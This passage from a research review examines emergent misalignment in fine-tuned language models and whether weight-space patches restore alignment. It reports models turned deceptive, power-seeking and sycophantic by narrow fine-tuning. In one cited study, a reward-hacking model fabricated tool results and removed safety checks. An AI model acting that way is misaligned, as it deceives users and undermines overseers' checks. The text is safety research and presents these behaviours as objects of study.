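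They conclude that any training along these directions has a large effect, good or bad. Some differences are small enough to be noise, since harmful training moved Qwen-2.5-1.5B only from 1.55 to 2.09 on the five-point scale. But the pattern held across models and for three ways of obtaining the subspace, including one that used safety data alone. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning are entangled in the original weights, and changes how the weights are represented to separate the two.

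Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) also object, in *You Snooze, You Lose*, that the right correction depends on the task. They trained a pair of LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B in each of eight fields, such as medicine and law, adding safety data for one adapter in each pair. The difference between the two is the correction that the unsafe adapter needs. Corrections from different fields were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart. One fixed direction therefore cannot repair all eight unsafe adapters, although Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger subspace spanning several corrections might.

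They also tested Safe LoRA and reported that it reduced attack success only from 71.39% to 53.71%, even though they gave it the safe adapter for the target field. This result is a poor guide to Safe LoRA's usual performance because they deliberately used base models, which had never learned to refuse, so that any refusals would have to come from the adapter. Shrinking an update moves a model back toward its starting point, which here was unsafe. But two related methods also did badly on instruction-tuned models, which started out safer. Safe Pruning LoRA lowered attack success from 54.14% to 46.78%, and CSULoRA, explained below, lowered it to 43.63%.

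The NeWTral method gives each adapter a different correction. It trains neural networks on pairs of adapters to predict the safe weights from the unsafe ones. One network makes small corrections, another makes large ones, and a router sets how much of each to use for each weight matrix. Attack success fell to 10.46% on average. Results were weaker on 14 adapters downloaded from a public website, where the share of coherent harmful answers to misuse prompts fell from 49.2% to 34.9%.

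In these experiments, across 16 combinations of model and network, attack success was lower when the correction pointed more closely towards the safe adapter, with a correlation of −0.51. Larger corrections had no clear benefit once direction was held fixed. This is compatible with the evidence from Safe LoRA, because a patch has to point in the right direction if there is no safe model to fall back to.

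As a side effect, NeWTral's large-correction network replaced a medical adapter's clinical tone with that of a generic helpful assistant, even on benign prompts, so a weight edit aimed at refusals can also change ordinary answers. Arazzi and colleagues counted this as a drawback. Their score for retained knowledge is higher when a patched model answers benign questions much as the unpatched one did. For an emergently misaligned adapter, a high score could partly reflect misalignment that survived the patch.

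### SafeMERGE and CSULoRA

Two other methods keep the subspace but rely on it less heavily. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use it only to find damaged layers. They compute the same C and apply the same cosine test, but they blend each flagged layer with a second LoRA adapter that they trained on safe responses to harmful prompts:

ΔW(merged) = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW(safe).

The best values of α were about 0.7 to 0.8, and the best thresholds were around 0.7. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to the DirectHarm set of harmful requests for models fine-tuned on grade-school maths.

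| Model | Original | Tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

Maths accuracy either rose or stayed within half a percentage point of the tuned model's. Three of the four patched models were safer than the originals. Shrinkage alone would not explain this, so the safe adapter must be contributing something new.

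Djuhera and colleagues describe the flagged layers as having updates at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it. By the algebra above, the cosine is never negative, so the test cannot detect opposition. The test still chose layers well. When they instead selected layers by Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the update, Llama-3.1-8B gave 17.4% unsafe responses and its maths accuracy fell from 78.2% to 42.1%.

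SafeMERGE is closer to RESTA than to Safe LoRA in how much of the task update it keeps. Flagged layers keep 70% to 80% of the update, and the others keep all of it. If that update carried a misaligned persona, the patch would work only if the safe adapter counteracted the persona. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned on benign data and measured safety with harmful requests, so their results don't show whether it would.

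CSULoRA, from Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaces the all-or-nothing projection with gradual shrinkage. It finds V's main output directions and its main input directions, keeping enough of each to account for 95% of V's squared size. It then splits the LoRA update into four blocks, according to whether the inputs and the outputs lie inside those sets. The block that is inside on both sides stays as it is. Every other block b is multiplied by

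γ = 1 / (1 + E(b)/E(ref)), with E(ref) = E(inside) + 0.05 E(total),

where E is a block's squared size. Suppose the inside block has a squared size of 1, the two mixed blocks 1.5 each, and the outside block 6. The total is 10, so E(ref) is 1.5. The mixed blocks keep half their strength, and the outside block keeps a fifth.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 19,000 benign examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the attack success rate from 2.69% to 60.58%. Safe LoRA, with τ at 0.5, did not help (62.12%), while CSULoRA reduced the rate to 1.73%. On Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA reduced the rate from 48.85% to 4.04%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 1.35%. CSULoRA also preserved most of the Llama model's gain in instruction following. The model scored 73.57% before tuning, 82.96% after tuning, and 79.20% with CSULoRA.

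Explicit shrinkage can therefore restore refusals very well, at least when the original model refuses and only a small part of the training data is harmful. The experiments did not compare V's directions with random ones, so they don't show whether CSULoRA needs a real safety subspace. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe their subspace as a proxy that may be entangled with other learning. They counted refusals by matching text patterns.

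That entanglement would matter most in the inside block, which CSULoRA preserves in full whether it points towards safety or against it. A model learns its assistant persona during chat training. If narrow harmful data shifts the persona along the same directions, CSULoRA would keep that part of the shift at full strength, even if the patched model refused harmful requests well.

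## Models that refuse harmful requests and are still misaligned

The argument about patches assumes that a model can refuse harmful requests well and still be broadly misaligned. The insecure-code GPT-4o was such a model. The jailbroken model refused fewer harmful requests but was less broadly misaligned, so it would have looked worse than the insecure-code model on a test made up only of harmful requests.

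Later experiments cover many more models and datasets, and their results are more mixed.

### StrongREJECT scores of misaligned models

StrongREJECT is a benchmark of forbidden requests on which a higher score normally means more harmful help. If emergent misalignment did not affect refusals, misaligned models would still score close to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* reports no strong signal on the benchmark for a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B, and a larger experiment may support this result.

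Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models to have one of four problems: emergent misalignment, reward hacking, sycophancy or reliance on spurious correlations. These models averaged 0.003 on StrongREJECT, where a higher score is usually read as more willingness to help with harmful requests. Yet the emergently misaligned ones gave misaligned answers 18.0% of the time on a test for that problem. The researchers then applied consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples or phrasings. Emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 runs, but the average StrongREJECT score across all four problems rose to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

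This result is weak evidence either way, partly because the paper is inconsistent about the scale. According to a figure caption, lower scores are safer, as in the benchmark's usual scoring, but according to the main text, higher scores are safer. If the main text were right, the misaligned models would have complied with nearly everything, and the result would count against the separation between refusal and alignment. The average also pools all four problems, and a model could score near zero by giving useless answers instead of refusing.

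### How EMERGE measures misalignment

EMERGE, the benchmark used in the study of eight models and thirteen datasets by Domingues and colleagues, allows a more detailed comparison. The researchers made 104 fine-tuned models by training each model once on each dataset with rank-32 LoRA. The datasets ranged from wrong career advice and insecure code to openly evil answers. The benchmark has 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each of eight behaviours, and each model answered every prompt ten times.

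Some of those prompts overlap with the training data. For example, a request for malware resembles the training task of a model tuned on insecure code. Before testing each model, the researchers therefore removed prompts on the subject of its training data.

They also trained a control model for every fine-tune. For twelve of the datasets, they paired the same prompts with aligned answers. For the insecure code control, they used secure code, mostly written for different prompts.

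If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the behaviour appears in every counted answer after fine-tuning. For instance, Gemma-3-12B gave deceptive answers about 40% of the time before fine-tuning and about 75% afterwards, averaged over the datasets. It rose 35 points out of a possible 60, which is a shift of roughly 0.59.

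The table gives the average shifts for models trained on harmful data and for their controls.

| Behaviour | Test prompts | Aligned answer | Harmful data | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Requests for harmful or illegal help | Refusal or safe reply | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| CBRN | Questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | Refusal or safe reply | 0.042 | −0.021 |
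| Abusive content | Requests for insults, and hateful statements to agree or disagree with | Refusal or safe reply | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Anti-human views | Power-seeking statements to agree or disagree with | Refusal or safe reply | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Deception | Pressure to deny a fact | Agrees with a reference | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Discrimination | Ambiguous scenarios that invite a stereotyped guess | Agrees with a reference | 0.236 | −0.007 |
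| Hallucination | Factual questions | Agrees with a reference | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Sycophancy | Users who assert wrong answers, doubt right ones or state their politics | Agrees with a reference | 0.127 | 0.000 |

Harmful data produced an average shift of 0.233, compared with −0.023 for the controls. Fine-tuning on similar prompts had almost no effect by itself, so the content of the answers must have caused most of the change. The one clear exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code. Training on code in general may therefore explain part of its shift on insecure code. No other control exceeded 0.090.

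### Two ways to count a refusal

Domingues and colleagues call the first four behaviours in the table refusal-defined. For these, a refusal counts as an aligned answer, and the misaligned rate is the share of all coherent answers that show the behaviour. They call the other four reference-defined. For these, the judge compares the answer with a known fact or a correct response. A refusal gives the judge nothing to compare, so the researchers leave refusals out of the rate.

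This difference matters when testing a patch. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent answers to dangerous requests, of which 80 are refusals, 10 are safe replies and 10 are harmful replies, so its misaligned rate is 10%. A patch that turned the harmful replies into refusals would bring the rate to zero.

Suppose the model gives 80 refusals, 10 unbiased answers and 10 stereotyped answers to the discrimination prompts. Its misaligned rate is 50%, because refusals are excluded and 10 of the other 20 responses are stereotyped. If a patch made the model refuse half of those 20 at random, the rate would still be 50% on average. The patch could lower the rate only by making the model's answers less biased, or by making it refuse specifically where it would have given a stereotyped answer.

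However, a score defined by refusals doesn't always measure harmful compliance. The anti-human prompts test whether the model agrees with statements about topics such as gaining power or avoiding human oversight. They aren't requests for harmful help, so an ordinary refusal screen would not include them. Such a screen could therefore also miss the average shift of 0.232 on these prompts.

### Gemma models that refused more after harmful training

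The table below shows how much each model changed, averaged over the thirteen datasets. The second column combines the eight behaviours, and the third gives the change in overall refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Refusal rate | Dangerous content | Discrimination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | 0.643 | 0.698 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | 0.275 | 0.333 | 0.446 |
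| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | 0.172 | 0.245 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | 0.083 | 0.207 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 | 0.105 | 0.224 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.005 |

Gemma-3-12B is the clearest case of misalignment without a fall in refusals. It shifted by 0.220 towards misalignment while refusing slightly more often. Most of the shift came from behaviours that more refusals would not fix. Its four reference-defined shifts average 0.28, compared with 0.13 for its refusal-defined shifts. Gemma-3-4B followed almost the same pattern, but it also lost 5.9 points on tests of general ability. Domingues and colleagues flag a result as potentially confounded when that loss reaches 5 points. Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3 points on those tests, so lost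 ability is a poor explanation for its shift.

Both models lost some of their safety behaviour. Gemma-3-12B gave harmful answers to about 9% of dangerous requests before tuning and about 16% after. A screen that compared the tuned model with the original would probably detect this increase, but one that allowed up to 20% harmful answers would not.

The refusal column also only roughly indicates how a model would do on a refusal screen, because it covers all kinds of prompts. Ministral's overall refusal rate fell by only 6.3 points, even though its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by 58 points. Either many of its new harmful answers replaced safe replies instead of refusals, or it refused other prompts more often. The small increases in the Gemma models' refusal rates could similarly come from prompts that a refusal screen wouldn't include.

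Gemma-4-31B is the closest example of a model that such a screen would miss. Its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose only from about 2.5% to 5.6%, and its CBRN score did not change, but its rate of deceptive answers rose from about 70% to 83%. The original model was already very deceptive on these prompts, so fine-tuning worsened an existing problem.

Much of the evidence for separation therefore rests on deception, which is one of the harder behaviours to judge. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well their two judge models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with a human annotator. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The judges scored 0.44 and 0.36 on deception, compared with averages of about 0.6 over all eight behaviours. These estimates are noisy because there were only about 22 answers per behaviour. Discrimination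 gives some independent support, because it shifted by more than 0.2 in both Gemma-3 models and the judges agreed with the annotator more on it than on deception.

Wang and colleagues found that deception can also increase without showing up on the open-ended questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on unit tests. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it claimed results from tools it could not use and removed safety checks to meet a goal more often than a model trained on honest answers.

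### Refusals often fall with alignment

The same benchmark also contains the best evidence against treating refusals and alignment as separate. Refusal rates fell in four of the eight models, including the three that shifted most towards misalignment. Ministral was the most misaligned model, and its refusal rate fell the most.

The EMERGE results on StrongREJECT also differ from those in *An Emergent Mirage*. Harmful fine-tuning produced an average shift of 0.226 on the StrongREJECT requests in the dangerous-content set. The shifts were 0.165 on requests from AdvBench and 0.169 on standard requests from HarmBench, two other common sources of refusal tests. A refusal screen would catch some emergently misaligned models, especially if its operator knew how the original model had behaved.

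The choice of model may explain much of the disagreement. Dangerous-content shifts ranged from zero in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.643 in Ministral, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another. The zero may reflect the limited reach of fine-tuning rather than strong alignment. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA update reached the attention projections in only 16 of its 64 layers.

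The eight behaviours also tended to rise and fall together. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average from its results and looked for patterns in what remained. A single component, which raised all eight behaviours, explained 77.5% of the variation. A model that became more biased than the others on a given dataset usually gave more dangerous answers too. A second component, which mostly tracked deception, explained another 9.8%.

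This makes lost refusals a useful warning sign in an unpatched fine-tuned model. But the correlation may not hold after a patch, because an edit chosen to raise refusals changes the warning sign directly and may leave the other behaviours unchanged. None of the EMERGE models had a patch, so the benchmark's results cannot show whether the other behaviours would also change.

### A model that never learned to refuse

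The experiments so far started with models that already refused harmful requests. The helpful-only GPT-4o from the introduction was not trained to refuse. Its developers filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its post-training data, then rewarded it for answering every query. If models stayed broadly aligned because they had learned to refuse, this model should have been broadly misaligned from the start.

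The model trained to answer everything had an initial misalignment score of 7%, which came from a few narrow habits. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The researchers think these habits probably generalised from the training to answer everything. Removing refusals can therefore cause some misalignment on ordinary questions.

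Further fine-tuning affected the model in three ways, depending on the data:

- Correct synthetic advice left the misalignment score about the same or lowered it.
- Ordinary human-written data and examples of reward hacking raised the score to as much as three times its original level, but almost entirely in the areas where the model already behaved badly.
- Incorrect synthetic advice and insecure code made the model broadly misaligned, with a pattern nearly identical to that of the safety-trained GPT-4o after the same training.

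The human-written data makes a patch harder to measure. A misalignment score can rise because fine-tuning has spread misalignment to new areas or because it has made an existing narrow problem more frequent. The overall percentage can be the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to check which prompts produced the bad answers.

Safety training mattered more in reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, a helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs than when it copies answers from a dataset. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests in some areas. Still, it suggests safety training can sometimes protect against broad misalignment, and a safety vector might provide part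 of that protection.

### What follows for patched models

A high refusal score does not prove that a model is broadly aligned. The insecure-code model is enough to show this. The Gemma results suggest that the problem is not limited to GPT-4o or insecure code, though that evidence is less clean.

Some models refuse harmful requests and are still misaligned, but this does not show that any particular patch leaves emergent misalignment in place. Testing that requires measuring the model's behaviour before and after the patch.

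Such a test would also need more than an overall misalignment score. Suppose a patch returned all four refusal-defined behaviours in EMERGE to their original levels and left the other four unchanged. Based on the average shifts for harmful data, the mean shift across the eight behaviours would fall from 0.21 to 0.13, or by about 39%. That would look like a partial cure for emergent misalignment, even though the model would be as deceptive, biased, sycophantic and prone to hallucination as it was before the patch.

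## What a safety vector changes inside the model

Whether a patch changes more than refusals depends partly on what its safety vector contains. Researchers use that name for two rather different objects.

### Narrow and broad safety vectors

A narrow safety vector comes from refusal data or from training a model to stop refusing and then reversing the change. RESTA's vector is narrow because Bhardwaj and colleagues made it from 100 unsafe answers to harmful questions. Zhou and colleagues start from the same kind of vector in LSSF.

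A broad safety vector is a chat model's weights minus those of its base model, which has had no chat training. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al.) uses this pair of models by default, and CSULoRA (Marchenko Breneur et al.) also uses it. The vector contains everything the model learned in chat training, including how to answer as a helpful assistant.

Suppose harmful fine-tuning has shifted both a model's refusals and its persona. The algebra of the earlier sections then gives different predictions for the two vectors, and the predictions reverse when the patch projects instead of adding:

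| Patch | Narrow vector | Broad vector |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector to the weights | Leaves most of the persona shift | Could counteract the persona shift |
| Project the update onto the vector's subspace | Discards most of the persona shift | Keeps whatever part of the shift lies in the subspace |

These predictions are tentative for two reasons. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, so a vector made from unsafe answers may include some change in persona. The second row describes a true projection, whereas Safe LoRA probably also shrinks the update a great deal.

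For Safe LoRA, the choice of vector may not matter much. Djuhera and colleagues built the subspace for Qwen-2 once with the base model and once with a model trained on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections were identical. This would be expected if most of Safe LoRA's effect comes from shrinking the LoRA update.

### How researchers extract the two directions

Most evidence on how refusals and personas work inside a model comes from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For every token, each layer reads a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that list. A direction is a vector in the space of such lists.

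A refusal direction, as in the steering experiments above, is the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use 32 prompts that the model should refuse and 32 harmless ones. They record the activations at a fixed token near the end of each prompt, then scale the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get the vector r.

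Researchers add a unit-length direction r to an activation x by computing x + αr, where α sets the strength. They remove it by computing x − (x·r)r, which leaves no component along r. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then x·r is 2. Removing r gives (0.8, −0.6), and adding it with a strength of 3 gives (3.8, 3.4). Adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones at high strength. Removing it makes the model comply with requests it would have refused.

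A misalignment direction comes from answers instead of prompts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, the researchers took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They ran a misaligned model on both answers and averaged its activations over the tokens of each. The direction is the average difference,

v = (1/50) Σ (h(misaligned) − h(aligned)),

scaled to length 1. Adding it to a Qwen2.5-3B model tuned on extreme-sports advice raised the number of misaligned answers from 30 to 48 out of 80. The researchers warn that such a direction may also capture differences in content or style.

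### One direction for several misaligned models

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that one direction can reduce misalignment in models tuned on different data. They extracted misalignment directions from Qwen2.5-14B models tuned on bad medical advice. Removing one from a model tuned on extreme-sports advice cut its misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. Adding one of the extracted directions to the original chat model made up to half of its answers misaligned.

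If this held generally, one fixed correction might repair many misaligned models. But the three datasets they used all contain similarly formatted bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested less similar datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

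Format seems to explain part of the difference. When the same medical advice was rewritten as code, the two versions produced directions in a Qwen model with a similarity of only 0.46. A correction that works for bad advice could therefore fail, or even backfire, for code.

Models tuned on similar advice also share some of their machinery. In the Qwen2.5-3B study, the researchers ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for the medical, financial and sports models alike. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original chat model would have produced:

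| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Returning five of the model's 576 heads to normal removed much of the misalignment. This is encouraging for patches, although the test used only nine prompts. A safety vector would have to change the same heads in the right way, and nobody appears to have checked whether one does.

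### The angle between refusal and misalignment

Let m be a misalignment direction of length 1. Adding αr to an activation changes its component along m by α times the cosine between r and m. If the cosine is −0.2 and α is 5, the component falls by 1. If the cosine is zero, the component doesn't change, at least in that layer.

No one appears to have published the cosine between a refusal direction and an emergent-misalignment direction. The closest figures come from Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They extracted a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to answer everything fully with instructions to be evasive and refuse. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The refusal direction's cosine with the assistant axis, which separates the default assistant from other characters,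 was closer to zero, at −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. For comparison, cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.045 in magnitude.

These figures are only a rough guide because a compliant persona differs from a misaligned one. They do show that a cosine can be a poor predictor of behaviour. The compliant direction was nearly at right angles to refusal, yet adding it to Llama cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction two layers later brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

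Zhong and Li also tried adding the refusal direction while the compliant persona was still active. Adding it at two late layers raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5%, according to a check for refusal phrases. Yet a safety classifier rated 53.7% of the responses unsafe, up from 41.9% under the persona alone. A different judge, which scored how much harmful detail the responses contained, found an improvement. Restoring refusals while the altered persona remained therefore had mixed results, even on harmful requests.

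Other work also suggests that different directions can have similar effects. Joad and colleagues extracted directions for eleven kinds of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them produced nearly the same balance between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Soligo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a model they had misaligned with a single rank-1 LoRA. The LoRA's output direction and the extracted misalignment direction both caused misalignment, although their cosine was just 0.04. The changes they produced in later layers were more similar, with a cosine of 0.42.

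A near-zero cosine similarity between the refusal and misalignment directions would therefore make it less likely that restoring refusals repairs the persona, but would not rule it out. Whether it does depends on how the patch affects later layers and, ultimately, the model's answers.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment that restored honesty, rather than refusal, in an emergently misaligned model. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two steering methods to add an honesty direction taken from the original model. Honesty rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its original level, while misalignment fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Although the experiment steered activations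 instead of editing weights, it shows that one trait can recover completely while more than half of the misalignment remains.

### Why a patch might work

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning mainly damages what chat training built, and that the misaligned behaviour is a return to the habits of the base model. If so, a broad safety vector should contain much of what the model needs to recover.

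Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and a misaligned model made by fine-tuning the chat model on insecure code. Giordani defined the alignment direction in each layer as the chat model's average activation on insecure-code examples minus the base model's. The misaligned model's position along this direction was close to the chat model's in early layers but moved back towards the base model's in deeper layers. The misaligned and base models also gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the chat model gave it a low probability.

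To explain why damage from code would spread to other topics, Giordani looked for the main directions in which chat training had changed the last layer's activations. The second most important direction for insecure code closely matched the most important one for toxic conversations. If one mechanism suppresses both, weakening it for code could also weaken it elsewhere.

This evidence is correlational, and Giordani didn't test a patch. None of the three models was tuned on secure code, so the drift might be an ordinary effect of further training. The alignment direction also includes every difference between how a chat model and its base model process code, including style, so movement back along it doesn't necessarily mean a loss of good values.

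The argument is weaker still where it relies on Giordani's report that insecure code often produced training signals opposed to those from the same code with an educational purpose. These comparisons used vectors with their mean subtracted. If that was the mean of both datasets together, even two groups of nearly identical signals would come out opposed, because each would lie on its own side of the average. Nadaf (2026) studied a different model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* and found that the first training steps on the two datasets affected unrelated questions in almost the same way. The effects had a correlation of 0.99 across groups of prompts, and insecure code pushed only about 7% harder towards misaligned answers.

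OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, gives stronger evidence that losing the assistant persona matters, because the researchers intervened on the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to look for features that became less active after GPT-4o models were trained on bad advice. Many of the most useful ones concerned giving advice or answering questions. The feature whose activity fell most responds to instructional, explanatory text and to the marker that opens an assistant's answer. Raising its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all of their misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

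Suppressing these helpful features in the original model was much less effective at causing misalignment. The researchers therefore think of them as protective, unlike the misaligned-persona features, which can make a model more or less misaligned. Losing the assistant persona may make a model easier to misalign but not be enough to misalign it.

This is stronger evidence for a broad vector than for a narrow one. Chat training makes a model answer as an assistant, so adding the difference between chat and base weights could make the protective features more active. A vector made from 100 unsafe answers might not have that effect. However, OpenAI raised a chosen feature at every token, which is much more targeted than adding a safety vector to the weights.

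### Why a patch might leave the persona alone

Nadaf argues that harmful fine-tuning makes a model use a persona it could already represent. On this account, a narrow vector could restore refusals without affecting the persona, because the two would depend on different parts of the model.

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, it had to be the source of any differences in the response's activations. In each of four fields, including code, Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces.

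The main experiments removed this persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, or added it to the original model:

| Model | Intervention on activations | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned | Random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| Original | Persona subspace added while answering | Up to 45.4% |

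The subspace overlaps the assistant direction with a mean cosine of 0.565, so the intervention might have been acting on the assistant persona. Nadaf therefore made the subspace orthogonal to the assistant direction and repeated the removal. Misalignment was again 0.0%, so the overlapping part of the subspace is not necessary for the effect. This counts against explaining emergent misalignment solely as the loss of an assistant persona, but it does not conflict with OpenAI's result. A model might need the persona subspace to become misaligned, while a sufficiently active assistant persona could still suppress the misalignment afterwards.

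Two further results count against patches. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the weight gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights. This had no effect: misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in that experiment's control run. Fine-tuning can apparently activate the persona through weight changes that don't point along the persona's directions, so an edit aimed at those directions could miss the cause. Removing the subspace from the activations of a model that fine-tuning had already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems more important for learning the misalignment than for expressing it.

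The experiments have a serious confound, which Nadaf acknowledges. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning its narrow harmful task, reducing its score from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. All the results also come from one model.

"Pre-existing" here means only that the subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted it from a chat model, so chat training might have created or strengthened it. The original chat model contains the subspace but isn't misaligned. A successful patch would therefore only have to return the model to its earlier use of the persona, not delete it.

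Evidence about refusal training gives another reason to doubt narrow vectors. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (October 2025) trained LoRAs only on harmful requests with safe responses, and found little overlap between these safety updates and the model's existing weights. It measured overlap as the largest cosine between any of an update's eight main input directions and any of the original weights' eight, which was typically below 0.1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 such cosines would be about 0.04 by chance, so the update was close to unrelated to those eight directions. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also found less overlap with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but the difference was sometimes small.

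Neither study measured overlap with a persona or misalignment direction, which could lie outside the main directions of the weights. In the October 2025 paper, LoRA refusal training changed activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak attempts. Like SPECTRA's edit, a patch with this property would probably leave an emergently misaligned model's answers to ordinary questions mostly unchanged.

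### The measurement that would decide

Nadaf proposes extracting the persona subspace from the base model, or at several points during chat training, to find out when it forms. This would show whether chat training builds the subspace, but not whether a safety vector moves a misaligned model back along it. Even if the base model already represents a reckless persona, chat training could have taught the model not to use it.

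A more direct test would measure what the patch does to activations on ordinary questions. Let s be a model's average position along its misalignment direction while it answers them. The share of the misalignment shift that the patch reverses is

(s(tuned) − s(patched)) / (s(tuned) − s(original)).

If the original model measures 1 along the direction, the tuned model 5 and the patched model 4.6, the patch has reversed only 10% of the shift. The direction should come from the same misaligned model, since Li and colleagues found that one taken from a different model can make matters worse.

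Researchers could apply a narrow vector and a broad vector to copies of one emergently misaligned model, each scaled to restore the same refusal rate, with a random vector as a control. They would also need to score the models' answers to the same questions, because a shift in activations may not change behaviour. If Giordani is right, the broad vector should reverse most of the activation shift and make the answers aligned again. If refusal and persona are as separate as Nadaf's account suggests, both vectors could restore refusals while reversing almost none of the shift. If only the broad vector reversed much of it, that would mean that patches can work, but that they shouldn't be made only from refusal data.

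## Weight edits tested on emergently misaligned models

Nobody appears to have compared narrow and broad safety vectors on the same misaligned model, but Kaczér and colleagues tested a broad one. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, they applied Safe LoRA to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models they had fine-tuned on harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Their safety vector was the difference between the Instruct model's weights and its base model's weights.

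### Safe LoRA on four misaligned models

Safe LoRA edits only the layers that fail a cosine test, and raising the threshold τ makes more layers fail. Kaczér and colleagues tried five thresholds. At each one they asked the eight standard questions in three formats, as well as 30 held-out questions from the field of the training data. Each cell below gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions (emergent misalignment), followed by the percentage for the held-out questions (in-domain misalignment).

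| Threshold τ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
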